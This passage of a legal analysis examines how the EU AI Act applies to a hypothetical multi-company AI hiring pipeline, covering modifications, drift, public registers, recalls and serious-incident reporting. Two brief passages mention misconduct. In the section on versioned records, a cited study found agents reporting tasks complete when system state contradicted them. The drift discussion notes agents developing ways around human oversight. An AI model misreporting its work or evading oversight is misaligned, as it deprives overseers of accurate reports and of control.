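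They also argue that developers inherently can't foresee their agents' intermediate steps, so a fixed "intended purpose" is a poor basis for regulation. This goes too far for the hiring pipeline. Integrator can't predict every prompt its orchestrator will write, but it knows that a table will go from Parser's agent to Ranker's. The argument is stronger for an orchestrator that finds its own sub-agents.

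Gardhouse and colleagues raise a harder problem, which they call "many hands". Several companies develop and deploy an agent, so responsibility is fragmented, and the Act relies too much on providers disclosing information to one another. They argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Allowing one company to hold several roles doesn't solve this problem when the relevant facts are spread across different companies.

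An experiment they describe suggests why disclosure may not be enough. Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its offices, and the machine lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better there. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Even with complete records from Anthropic's offices, the newspaper might not have foreseen this. This is one informal trial with a vending machine, but a hiring product that works well for one customer could also fail for another.

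The many-hands argument still leaves Integrator responsible for the whole product as its provider, and Integrator can't avoid this by blaming Parser's table. But to see the danger, Integrator needs three facts that others hold. Parser knows which CVs it tested, Ranker knows how heavily its agent penalises a gap, and Employer knows that everyone below tenth place is rejected.

Article 25(4) could bring the first two facts together if Integrator asks the right questions, but few people would think to ask about columns before something went wrong. A good agreement would therefore also require Parser to report failures it discovers after signing, and Integrator would have to tell Parser what kinds of CV its customers receive. The third fact would have to come from Employer, under a contract that Article 25 doesn't require.

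## When a changed pipeline becomes a new system

Integrator assesses its product before the first sale, but the pipeline will change after that. Modelmaker, Ranker, Employer and Integrator can all change it, and some changes turn it into a new AI system that needs a new conformity assessment.

The examples below take place after the high-risk rules for hiring start to apply in December 2027.

### The test for a substantial modification

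Article 3(23), in the European Commission's online copy, defines a substantial modification. All of the following must be true:

- The change comes after the system has gone on the market or into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or it alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

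According to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory text published online by the European Commission, the changed system should count as a new one and undergo a new assessment. The recital covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system, but only the article is binding, and it requires an actual effect. Integrator could therefore move to a new operating system, rerun its tests and carry on without a new assessment if the results stayed the same.

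Neither text limits the test to changes for the worse. Suppose Parser corrects the fault with two-column CVs, which makes Integrator's product more accurate. The correction literally affects the product's compliance, but requiring a new assessment for it would be perverse. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the test to older EU product rules. Under the Commission's guide to those rules, a modified product counts as new only if, among other things, the hazard has changed or the risk has increased. Parser's correction neither changes the hazard nor increases the risk. The guide also lets companies skip tests on anything the change doesn't affect, so a new assessment can be much less work than the first.

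Providers can avoid some new assessments by planning for changes. Article 43(4) lets a system keep learning after sale without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. Other planned changes, such as a scheduled replacement of the model, don't need this exception because the definition of substantial modification already excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned in its assessment.

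A provider therefore has reason to plan broadly, and Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice. But the plan must be specific enough to assess, and a note that the model may change from time to time would hardly be enough. Integrator could instead write that it may adopt a later version of Modelmaker's model if that version's error rate on the same 500 test applications is at most one percentage point above the original's.

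The Act does not specify how detailed such a plan must be, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and don't count as substantial, like the existing EU guidance on medical software.

### Five changes to the hiring pipeline

| Change | Who makes it | Who could notice it | Does a new assessment follow? |
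|---|---|---|---|
| Modelmaker silently updates its model | Modelmaker | Integrator, by rerunning its tests | Only if the update affects compliance and goes beyond Integrator's plan |
| Integrator switches to another model | Integrator | Integrator | Probably, unless it assessed the second model in advance |
| Employer adds the email tool | Employer | Employer, and Integrator if the scaffold reports new tools | Probably, by Employer |
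| Ranker fine-tunes its agent on past hires | Ranker | Ranker, and Integrator by testing | Possibly, with a separate answer for each company's system |
| Accumulated memory shifts the rankings | Nobody in particular | Integrator, by comparing rankings with the original results | Yes, once the shift affects compliance and exceeds any planned limits |

Modelmaker's model writes the orchestrator's plan and the summaries for the recruiter. Suppose Modelmaker installs a new version under the old name, and the summaries no longer mention gaps in employment. Modelmaker has no reason to think this matters. Integrator would notice only if it reran its tests or read enough summaries. If recruiters can no longer see the reasons for the ranking, the update affects human oversight, and Integrator would have to correct the summaries or reassess the product.

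A third party that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. Read literally, this rule could make Modelmaker the provider of every high-risk product that its update altered, though Modelmaker may not know which products those are. A more sensible reading is that Modelmaker changed only its own model, and that Integrator remains responsible for a product whose parts can change.

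When Integrator replaces Modelmaker's model with a competitor's, it at least knows that something has changed. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which the vendor of a hiring tool moves to a newer general-purpose model and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether the tool needs a second assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated the move. In Integrator's hiring pipeline, the model doesn't rank candidates, but a new one might skip Parser's agent for short CVs and send the raw text to Ranker's agent. Integrator could avoid a second assessment by testing both models at the start.

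It might also try the new model on every tenth real application before deciding. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a regulator could treat such a trial as deployment of the modified system. The Act allows real-world tests of high-risk systems if they meet requirements that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

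Employer's email tool probably makes the largest difference to applicants, because fifty out of sixty now receive a rejection that no human has considered. Schnurr lists new external tools and new arrangements for human oversight among the changes that could affect compliance, and the email tool involves both. The pipeline's purpose is still recruitment, so it is harder to argue that a change of purpose makes it a new system.

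Employer could reply that Integrator sells a product that accepts extra tools and must have foreseen some. But Integrator could have foreseen a calendar tool without foreseeing automatic rejections. Unless Integrator's assessment covered automatic rejections, Employer probably needs a new assessment as the new provider. Employer would have a better case if it had only moved a cut-off on a settings screen that Integrator supplied, although Schnurr does not settle even that case.

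Schnurr points out that the Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. Integrator might keep updating the system's documentation after the provider's duties have passed to Employer, while Employer still thinks of itself as a customer.

Ranker fine-tunes its agent by training it further on the records of people its customers have hired. If past recruiters avoided applicants with gaps in employment, the agent may learn to mark gaps down more heavily. If Ranker planned for yearly retraining in its own assessment, the retraining does not make its agent a new system. But that plan is not part of Integrator's assessment.

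Schnurr describes the same problem in a hospital. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. A planned update then makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. The second may perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because its provider tested it with the old scores.

Schnurr finds it unclear where the modification lies in such a chain. The definition suggests an answer, since it refers to the assessment by the system's own provider. Integrator would therefore have to compare the effect of Ranker's update with Integrator's own assessment, regardless of what Ranker had planned.

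The last change can happen without anyone deciding to make it. Suppose the orchestrator records which applicants the recruiter interviews and passes these notes to Ranker's agent with the next vacancy. After six months, the rankings favour applicants from three large employers, although no company has released an update. The recital describes learning as a system automatically adapting how it performs its functions, which seems broad enough to include stored notes. Integrator could therefore have planned for the effect and set limits. Without a plan, the rankings may eventually shift enough to affect compliance, but it would be hard to say exactly when the product became a new system.

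Small updates can add up in the same way. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though this would add to companies' costs. Suppose Integrator compares each month's error rate with the previous month's and investigates any rise above one percentage point. A rise of 0.4 points a month would never trigger an investigation, but would add up to 4.8 points in a year. Since the definition refers to the initial assessment, Integrator should compare every month with the original results.

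### The one-third rule for models

A separate test applies to companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, as Ranker would if its agent ran on an open-weight one. In its guidelines on these models, the European Commission (2025) treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

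The European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D for many large language models, where C is the number of floating-point operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model processes in training. Suppose the original model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Ranker fine-tunes all the parameters on one million past applications of 2,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, for a total of 6 billion tokens.

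| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| One-third threshold | 7.2 × 10^23 ÷ 3 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Ranker's fine-tuning | 6 × 8 billion × 6 billion | 2.9 × 10^20 |

Ranker has used about 0.04% of the original compute. The parameter count is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so Ranker would reach the threshold only by training on a third as many tokens as the original developer. That is 5 trillion tokens, or more than 800 million applications.

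If Ranker doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a substitute threshold of a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. In this example the substitute is about seven times stricter than the real one, but Ranker is still more than a hundred times below it.

The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and those that do must document only the modification, including any new training data. If Ranker fine-tuned Modelmaker's model through an API, Ranker might not count as the modifier, because control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

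This measure covers only training, so it does not count scaffolds and tools. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For models with systemic risk, it also counts other compute, such as what a developer uses to generate private training data. Employer's email tool updates no parameters, so its share is zero. The same is true of a new prompt, a longer memory or another sub-agent.

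This is reasonable for deciding who must document a model's training, but the figure is a poor guide to how much a pipeline has changed. Ranker's change, at 0.04%, could still be a substantial modification of its agent. Modelmaker could train its own model further with half the original compute, and the Commission's guidelines would still treat it as the same model. That would be true even if the update turned Integrator's product into a new system.

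### Three kinds of change while an agent runs

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change during use:

- Foreseen adaptation includes choosing tools from a documented catalogue, looking up documents and using what the agent has learned within a session. If the provider tested and documented these behaviours, they are part of the assessed system.
- Continued learning changes the model's parameters, for example through training on users' feedback. It may be a substantial modification unless the provider planned it.
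- Emergent drift happens when an agent finds unexpected ways to combine its tools, builds up memory that changes how it works, or develops ways around human oversight.

The orchestrator's notes on interviewed applicants are a mild case of emergent drift. The other four changes to the pipeline each happen on a specific date, and older product rules can handle such changes fairly well. Those rules apply when somebody makes a modified product available again, but an agent can drift for months without a new release. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

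They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently" go on the EU market, because a provider that can't tell when its system has left the range it assessed can't show that it meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after sale.

In April 2026, before the AI Omnibus postponed the requirements, Nannini and colleagues described them as already binding. For hiring, they don't apply until December 2027, so until then they don't stop Integrator from selling an agent with untraceable drift.

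After that date, the conclusion is right if "untraceable" means that the provider cannot detect the drift at all, but then it is almost true by definition, because the Act requires logs and monitoring. Many agents may drift in ways that a provider can detect but not explain. Integrator could rank the same sixty test applications every week and, if the order changed, clear the memory or suspend the product before it knew the cause. Nannini and colleagues themselves cite a study by Rath that found that drift in multi-agent systems can be measured, although it does not progress steadily and current monitoring tools are not designed to detect it.

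Tests will still miss some problems. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with k tools and n steps can take up to k^n paths. Four tools and six steps allow up to 4,096 paths, and adding Employer's email tool raises that to 15,625. Most of these paths are pointless, such as sending six emails in a row, but each can produce different results for different CVs, so Integrator can test only a sample.

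But the Act doesn't require complete knowledge. Nannini and colleagues write in the same paper that providers need not have solved these problems before sale, as long as they have addressed them to the degree the requirements demand. This fits poorly with a flat ban on selling agents that can drift. The rule seems narrower: from December 2027, Integrator may sell such an agent only if it has a reliable way to notice drift and a plan for responding to it.

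### Versioned records

Nannini and colleagues propose that providers treat an agent's running state like a version of software. The provider would save the agent's tool list, memory contents, and current permissions and policies at set intervals. It would also compare the agent's behaviour with the conformity assessment results, set thresholds that trigger a review, and document how it will decide whether a change is a substantial modification.

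Suppose Integrator saves the state on the first of each month. June's record contains an email tool that May's did not, so Integrator learns within weeks that Employer connected it. If the rankings have shifted, Integrator can load May's memory and rank the test applications again. If the old order returns, the memory is the likely cause. Integrator would have to repeat each run several times to be confident, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

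The records should not rely on the agent's account of its work. Nannini and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying system contradicted those reports. Integrator should therefore take the list of rejections from Employer's mail server, if Employer agrees.

Suppliers' closed parts are harder to record. Integrator can save the address, version number and advertised skills of Ranker's agent, but the agent's model, prompts and memory are on Ranker's servers. If Ranker fine-tunes the agent and keeps the version number, Integrator's records from before and after the change look the same. Integrator's tests might show that something outside its own parts has changed, but Integrator couldn't restore the old agent to check whether the agent was the cause.

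Two test CVs, identical except for a four-year employment gap in one, would narrow the search. If the gap moved an applicant down five places in May and twenty in June, Integrator would at least know what to ask Ranker. Their contract could also require Ranker to number every change and keep old versions available for six months. When an agent finds its tools at run time, there is no such contract with the tools' suppliers, and as Nannini and colleagues note, the Act only encourages those suppliers to cooperate.

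Saved memory also contains personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority wants agents' memory to have strict retention periods and allow erasure. If the payroll clerk has her data erased, Integrator may have to delete it from its saved copies too, and it could then no longer reproduce the exact state in which its product ranked her 41st.

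## What the public registers record

An integrator's saved records of its product stay inside the company, so outsiders will have to rely mostly on the EU database for high-risk AI systems, which Article 71 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to set up. The database does not exist yet. *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Henning, 2026) reports that the Commission now seems to be aiming for the second half of 2027.

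### Who registers, and when

Article 49 of the EU AI Act puts the main duty to register on providers. A provider must register itself and any high-risk system with a use listed in Annex III before selling the system or putting it into service. A provider that considers its system not to be high-risk under Article 6(3) must also register both, but on a shorter form. Providers register AI for critical infrastructure in national registers instead of the EU database.

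Deployers register only if they are public authorities or EU bodies, or act for one. They select the provider's entry and add their own use of the system. If Employer were a city council, anyone could see in the register that it used Integrator's product, and could read summaries of its assessments of how that use affects fundamental rights and data protection.

The start date for registration is not entirely clear. The AI Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but registration is in Section 5, as the contents list beside the European Commission's *Article 71* (2026) shows. Henning points out that companies might therefore still have had to register by 2 August 2026.

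The better reading is that nobody has to register a hiring system before 2 December 2027. The rule that makes hiring systems high-risk and the exemption from it are both in Section 1, which doesn't apply yet. The entry for a high-risk hiring system must also include a declaration that the system meets the requirements in Section 2, which don't apply yet either.

Even then, many older products will be missing from the register. The grace period for systems already on the market covers every unit of the same type and model, according to a recital in the European Parliament and Council's text of the Omnibus. If Integrator sells one copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without an entry.

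### The entry for the hiring pipeline

Annex VIII of the Act lists thirteen fields of information that a provider of a high-risk system must submit. The table groups these fields and gives the entries for Integrator's product.

| Field | Integrator's entry |
|---|---|
| Provider, plus any representative or person submitting the form | Integrator, with address and contact details |
| Trade name and any other unambiguous reference | Product name, version 1.0 |
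| Intended purpose, and "components and functions supported" | Ranks job applicants and summarises the top ten for recruiters |
| Inputs and operating logic, in brief | CVs and job descriptions; a language model coordinates reading and ranking |
| Status | On the market |
| Certificate from an outside assessment body | None, because Integrator does its own assessment |
| Member states where the system is available | Germany, Ireland and Spain |
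| Declaration of conformity | Copy attached |
| Instructions for use | Electronic copy attached |
| Web address for more information | Left blank, because it is optional |

This entry looks complete, but it does not name Modelmaker, Parser or Ranker. The field closest to a parts list covers "components and functions supported through this AI system". "Supported through" more naturally describes what the system helps with than what it contains, though someone could argue that the field requires Integrator to list the agents inside its product. Integrator could name its suppliers in the instructions for use, but no field requires it to.

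The trade name field is meant to make the system traceable, but not necessarily its parts, and it doesn't require an official number. A provider that tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions must submit a "Union-wide unique single identification number" for the test, but the form for finished products has no field for one.

Integrator must keep the entry up to date, but it could replace Modelmaker's model with a competitor's and every answer in the table would still be true. If the replacement is a substantial modification, the product counts as a new system and presumably needs a new entry, which might differ from the old one only in the version number.

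The employer might also need a register entry. If its email tool makes the employer the provider of a modified system, it must register that system before using it.

### The shorter form for exempted systems

The European Commission proposed to drop registration for systems that providers consider exempt, which would have removed the need for Parser's entry. IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society and some legislators feared an enforcement loophole. The final law kept the duty to register but requires fewer details, as the law firm Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains.

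In a recital, the European Parliament and Council call the register entries for exempt systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they deleted two of the nine fields, so a provider no longer has to summarise why its system is exempt or list the member states where it is available.

Parser would still register its contact details, the agent's name, purpose and status, and the exemption it relies on. A reader of the register would see Parser's claim that the agent performs a narrow procedural task, but not the reasons for that claim. Those reasons matter because one extra feature, such as flagging gaps in employment, could disqualify the agent from the exemption. Parser must write down its full assessment before selling the agent, and national authorities can request it, but applicants, journalists and competitors can't.

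The missing list of countries also matters because, if two-column CVs are normal in one member state, an authority there would want to know whether anyone sells Parser's agent locally. The legislators deleted the field on member states but left it in Article 49's list of fields for exempted systems in the database's non-public section.

Parser might not need an entry. If it sold the agent as a reader for any kind of document and properly excluded hiring and the other Annex III uses, it would have no listed use to register, even if Integrator connected the agent to a ranking system.

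### What a reader could find out

Most of the database will be public. Article 71 requires the information to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so a researcher could download every public entry and search it. Entries on real-world tests are open only to the authorities and the Commission unless the provider agrees to publish them.

Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section with fewer fields. For example, their providers do not describe the operating logic or attach instructions. Hiring is not one of the restricted areas, so even a police force's recruitment software would have a public entry.

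The payroll clerk could look up Integrator's product and read what it is for, but only if she already knew that Employer used it. She could also find separate entries for Parser's and Ranker's agents if both companies sell them for recruitment. The three entries would not show her that the systems had handled the same CV.

A researcher who searched for "Ranker" would find Ranker's own entry and any product whose provider happened to mention the name. If thirty products contained the agent and four providers mentioned it, the search would miss twenty-six products, and the researcher couldn't tell how many were missing. A search for Modelmaker's model would have the same gap, and the model has no entry of its own because the database covers only systems.

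### A separate list for the largest models

Models with systemic risk follow a different procedure under Article 52. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to show that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model without having been notified. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

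This duty is much further along than the database because the AI Office has been enforcing the model rules since August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

If Modelmaker's model is large enough, it will be on the list, but Article 52 doesn't require Modelmaker to name the products built on it. A smaller general-purpose model won't be on the list, although its provider must publish a summary of the training content. In either case, no public record lists the products that depend on the model.

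### China's filings

China's registers do make part of this connection. The *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services* have been in force since March 2022. They require a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, within ten working days of launch. The company submits its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

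The registered unit is an algorithm in a particular company's service. Since January 2023, rules on synthetic content have extended filing to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Each entry in the regulator's lists for such content gives the algorithm, the company, the product, and whether the company provides the service or supplies the technology.

Since August 2023, public generative AI services with the same kind of influence have also had to pass a security assessment. If an application only calls a model that has already completed its filing, for instance through an API, its operator registers with the regulator's local office instead of repeating the full procedure. The operator must also show users the model's name and filing number.

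Suppose Integrator offered Chinese job seekers a public careers chatbot built on a model that Modelmaker had made and filed. A user could read the model's name in the chatbot and look up the filing. If the model later turned out to be faulty, the regulator could search for other applications registered as using it. Neither search is possible in the EU database.

But the Chinese approach would help little with the hiring pipeline, because it traces the model and the payroll clerk's problem began in Parser's agent. The generative AI rules cover services offered to the public, so a product that Integrator sells only to employers may fall outside them. China designed these filings mainly to control online content, not to address errors such as a wrong date in a CV.

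### An unofficial register of agents

Researchers have tried to document agents without waiting for governments. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues (2026), covers 30 agents. To qualify, an agent had to act with considerable autonomy, be prominent enough in the market or with the public, and be generally available. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information and correspondence with developers.

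They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on outside testing for 23. Companies may have tested those agents and kept the results private, but a buyer such as Integrator can learn little about that testing before signing a contract.

The index has fields that Annex VIII lacks, including one for the underlying model. Most of the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so a fault in one family could affect many products from unrelated companies. A reader could not learn about this shared dependence from the EU database.

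However, the index is of limited use for tracing parts. Developers don't have to answer the researchers' questions. The selection rule favours well-known products, so Parser and Ranker, which mostly work unseen inside other companies' software, would probably not qualify. The index also dates from 2025, and agents change too quickly for an annual survey to show which version is running today.

### Recalling a shared part

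Suppose that in March 2028 a regulator finds that the latest version of Ranker's agent unlawfully disadvantages people who took time off to care for children. Article 3 defines a recall as getting an AI system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Ranker's agent is an AI system, so the regulator can have it recalled, but the products that contain it are hard to find.

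If the agent runs only on Ranker's servers, the regulator hardly needs a register to stop it, because Ranker can switch it off for everyone in an afternoon. But thirty hiring products would then stop ranking or switch to a substitute that nobody had assessed. Their providers would need a warning first, and would also need to know which past rankings to check.

Copies that customers run on their own servers are harder to recall. The database would give the regulator Ranker's address and the countries where Ranker sells the agent. Ranker could then mark its own entry as "recalled", while Integrator's entry still showed a product on the market.

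The regulator's best source would be the written agreements that Article 25(4) requires between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. Ranker should have one for every such product it knowingly supplies. Together these agreements work like a parts register, but each company keeps its own in its files. The regulator could ask Ranker who its customers are, then ask Integrator who its resellers are, then ask the resellers which employers use the product. If each answer took a week, the search would take three weeks, and the faulty agent could keep ranking applicants in the meantime.

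This method fails for the open-source library because its developers have no agreement with Integrator and no list of users. If they discovered a flaw that mixed up applicants' files, they could publish a warning and hope that Integrator read it. A register of parts would therefore be most useful for parts like this library, for which the Act currently requires the least paperwork.

A few more fields would make the database much better at supporting recalls:

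| Added field | What it would allow | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent number for each registered system | Entries could refer to one another reliably | Parts outside the database need numbers too |
| Models, AI systems and main software libraries built in | A search for every product with Ranker's agent | Suppliers' names may be trade secrets |
| Version of each part, with dates of use | Finding the period when a fault mattered | Suppliers can change hosted parts without notice |
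| Who runs each part | Knowing whether one company can switch it off | Some products use both hosted and installed copies |
| Contact for urgent safety warnings | Reaching all affected providers on the same day | Someone has to keep the address current |

Integrator might reasonably object that a public parts list would help competitors copy its product. The database already has a restricted section, so the list could go there, where only authorities could see it. The public could still see the name of the underlying model, as in China. This would do Integrator little harm, since model developers often advertise their customers anyway.

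The European Commission can't add the fields on its own, because Annex VIII is not among the annexes the Act lets it amend. It may be able to require a parts list through the declaration of conformity instead. Article 47(5) lets the Commission add elements to the declaration when technical progress makes them necessary, and every provider's entry for a high-risk system in the public section of the database includes a copy of the declaration. The parts list would therefore be public, and would stay public unless the law changed. The database would still lack parts lists for systems in the restricted section, whose entries don't include the declaration, and for exempted systems such as Parser's agent, which need no declaration.

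The Commission could also make a modest start without new legal power. It has to consult experts when it decides how the database will work, and it could include an optional, searchable field for components. Careful providers would probably fill it in, but the ones a regulator most needs to find might not.

An orchestrator that chooses its agents at run time would need a different kind of entry. Its provider could register the catalogue of agents it chooses from. But if the catalogue held ten CV readers and one was faulty, a regulator would learn only that the faulty one might have read a particular application. The regulator would need the logs of that task to find out whether it did.

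## Reporting a serious incident across several companies

A register shows authorities which products are on sale but not which have harmed someone, so Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. Reporting is fairly simple when one company makes the whole product. In the hiring pipeline, however, one company may notice the harm while a second has to report it and a third can explain it.

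### Which harms count

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

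The European Commission's draft gives fairly concrete thresholds for most kinds of serious incident. An illness that puts someone in hospital can count as serious harm to health. A disruption can be irreversible if it destroys a power substation that takes years to replace. Damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count as serious.

Of the harms listed in Article 3(49), a hiring product is most likely to cause an infringement of fundamental rights. For this harm alone, the article does not include the word "serious", but the European Commission would still require reports only of infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". (The Charter is the EU's list of fundamental rights.) The practical argument for this threshold is good, since authorities could otherwise be overwhelmed by reports that need no action. The legal argument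 is weaker. The Commission reasons that the duty covers only serious incidents, but the legislators defined "serious incident" in Article 3(49) and did not include this threshold.

The payroll clerk's case would probably not be reportable under the draft. Parser's wrong dates may breach the accuracy rule in EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, but one affected applicant does not make the breach large-scale. The Commission does give the example of a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. That example does not mention age, but the Charter also prohibits age discrimination, and an EU directive from 2000 bans it in employment unless there is a good justification.

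The words "directly or indirectly" cover harm caused by somebody acting on a system's output. The Commission asks whether the harm, in its concrete form, would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and a likely causal link is enough. If a recruitment system discards good candidates because of their gender and the employer looks only at the rest, the system has indirectly harmed the discarded candidates. The Commission would exclude harm from users' unexpected errors or from use that the provider couldn't reasonably foresee.

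This test works better for a whole pipeline than for its parts. Suppose Modelmaker's model instructs Ranker's agent to prefer recent graduates, and the agent would prefer them anyway. Removing either the instruction or the agent's own preference would still leave older applicants at the bottom of the list, so neither part passes the test alone. Integrator's whole product passes, because those applicants would not have lost their places without it.

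### Deadlines and recipients

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If it doesn't have all the facts yet, it can file an incomplete report first.

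The report goes to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. If the provider doesn't know where that was, the Commission would use the deployer's place of business. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect them.

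Article 26(5) requires a deployer that has identified a serious incident to immediately inform first the provider, and then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties under Article 73 pass to the deployer. The Commission would consider the provider unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

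It is less clear whose awareness starts the 15 days. According to *Article 73*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the article, the period begins when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The mention of the deployer probably covers cases where a deployer has to report in the provider's place, and the Commission mentions only the provider when it explains the 15-day limit. But the wording could also mean that Integrator's 15 days start when Employer discovers the incident, so a cautious provider would count from the date whichever company became aware first.

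The European Commission's proposed reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has separate fields for the date of detection and the date when the company became aware that the incident was reportable. The draft guidance does not specify how far apart these dates may be.

### When reports can first be due

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published only a draft, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

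Nothing suggests that the Commission had adopted a final version of the guidance by early December 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which already takes account of the AI Omnibus. The draft also needs more work, since one paragraph contains only the words "For example" and an ellipsis.

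The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But, as with registration, it has no practical effect until the postponed rules start to classify systems as high-risk. The Omnibus also postponed the deployer's duty to inform. Latvijas Banka therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the start of reporting for hiring and other Annex III systems. A provider that learned of a serious incident that day would have to report it by 17 December, or by 4 December for a widespread infringement.

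The grace period for older systems also covers reporting, so a discriminatory product could go unreported only because Integrator first sold it before December 2027.

### Older applicants at the bottom of the list

The following incident takes place in October 2028. Integrator first sold its current design in January 2028, to employers in Spain, Germany and Ireland. Employer is in Spain. Integrator's conformity assessment covered Employer's email tool, so Integrator is still the provider.

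On Monday 2 October, an analyst in Employer's HR department reviews the 40 vacancies for which it has used the product. Each had 60 applicants, of whom ten reached the recruiter and 50 received an automatic rejection. Of the 2,000 applicants under 50, 380 (19%) reached the recruiter, compared with 20 of the 400 older applicants (5%). If both groups had the same success rate, about 67 older applicants would have reached the recruiter.

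The figures don't prove unlawful discrimination, because the older applicants might have been less qualified for these jobs. But under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The employer stops using the product but waits for its lawyer before telling anyone, which is probably too slow.

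On Wednesday the lawyer concludes that nothing justifies the difference. If 400 applicants are a large enough scale, Employer has now identified a serious incident and has 24 hours to inform Integrator. It emails Integrator that afternoon and then notifies the Spanish authority. Employer knows the applicants' ages and who was rejected, but not why the product ranked them as it did.

Integrator answers on Thursday morning. If the email had gone to an unattended sales address, Employer would have taken over the provider's duties by Thursday afternoon. It could have filed an incomplete report, but it could hardly have investigated agents on other companies' servers. Neither the Act nor the draft explains whether the duties return to Integrator if it replies the following Monday. The European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the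 questionnaire for comments on the draft, asked for further examples of when a deployer can't reach a provider, and a rule for weekends would be useful.

On Friday 6 October, Integrator reruns a September vacancy on a copy of its scaffold. It changes only the year in which ten older applicants gained their qualifications, from about 1990 to 2015, and they rise by an average of 14 places. Three explanations remain:

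- Modelmaker's model, which writes the orchestrator's instructions, may be telling Ranker's agent to prefer recent graduates.
- Ranker's agent may prefer them whatever its instructions are.
- Both may work as their makers described, and the harm comes from Integrator's decision to forward a column of dates that Ranker's agent was not supposed to receive.

Integrator doesn't need to know which explanation is right before it reports. Article 73 refers to a causal link with the AI system, and the test makes a link with the product as a whole likely. Integrator therefore has to report on Friday, although the 15-day limit would not expire until 19 October, or 17 October if it began with the analyst's discovery.

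Integrator also has to decide whether to tell Ranker. If Integrator is a deployer of Ranker's agent as well as the provider of its own product, it must inform Ranker within 24 hours. Because Ranker sells a high-risk system of its own, the message would start a second reporting period, ending on 21 October. If Integrator is not a deployer, Ranker might learn of the incident only through a warning required by their contract or from news reports.

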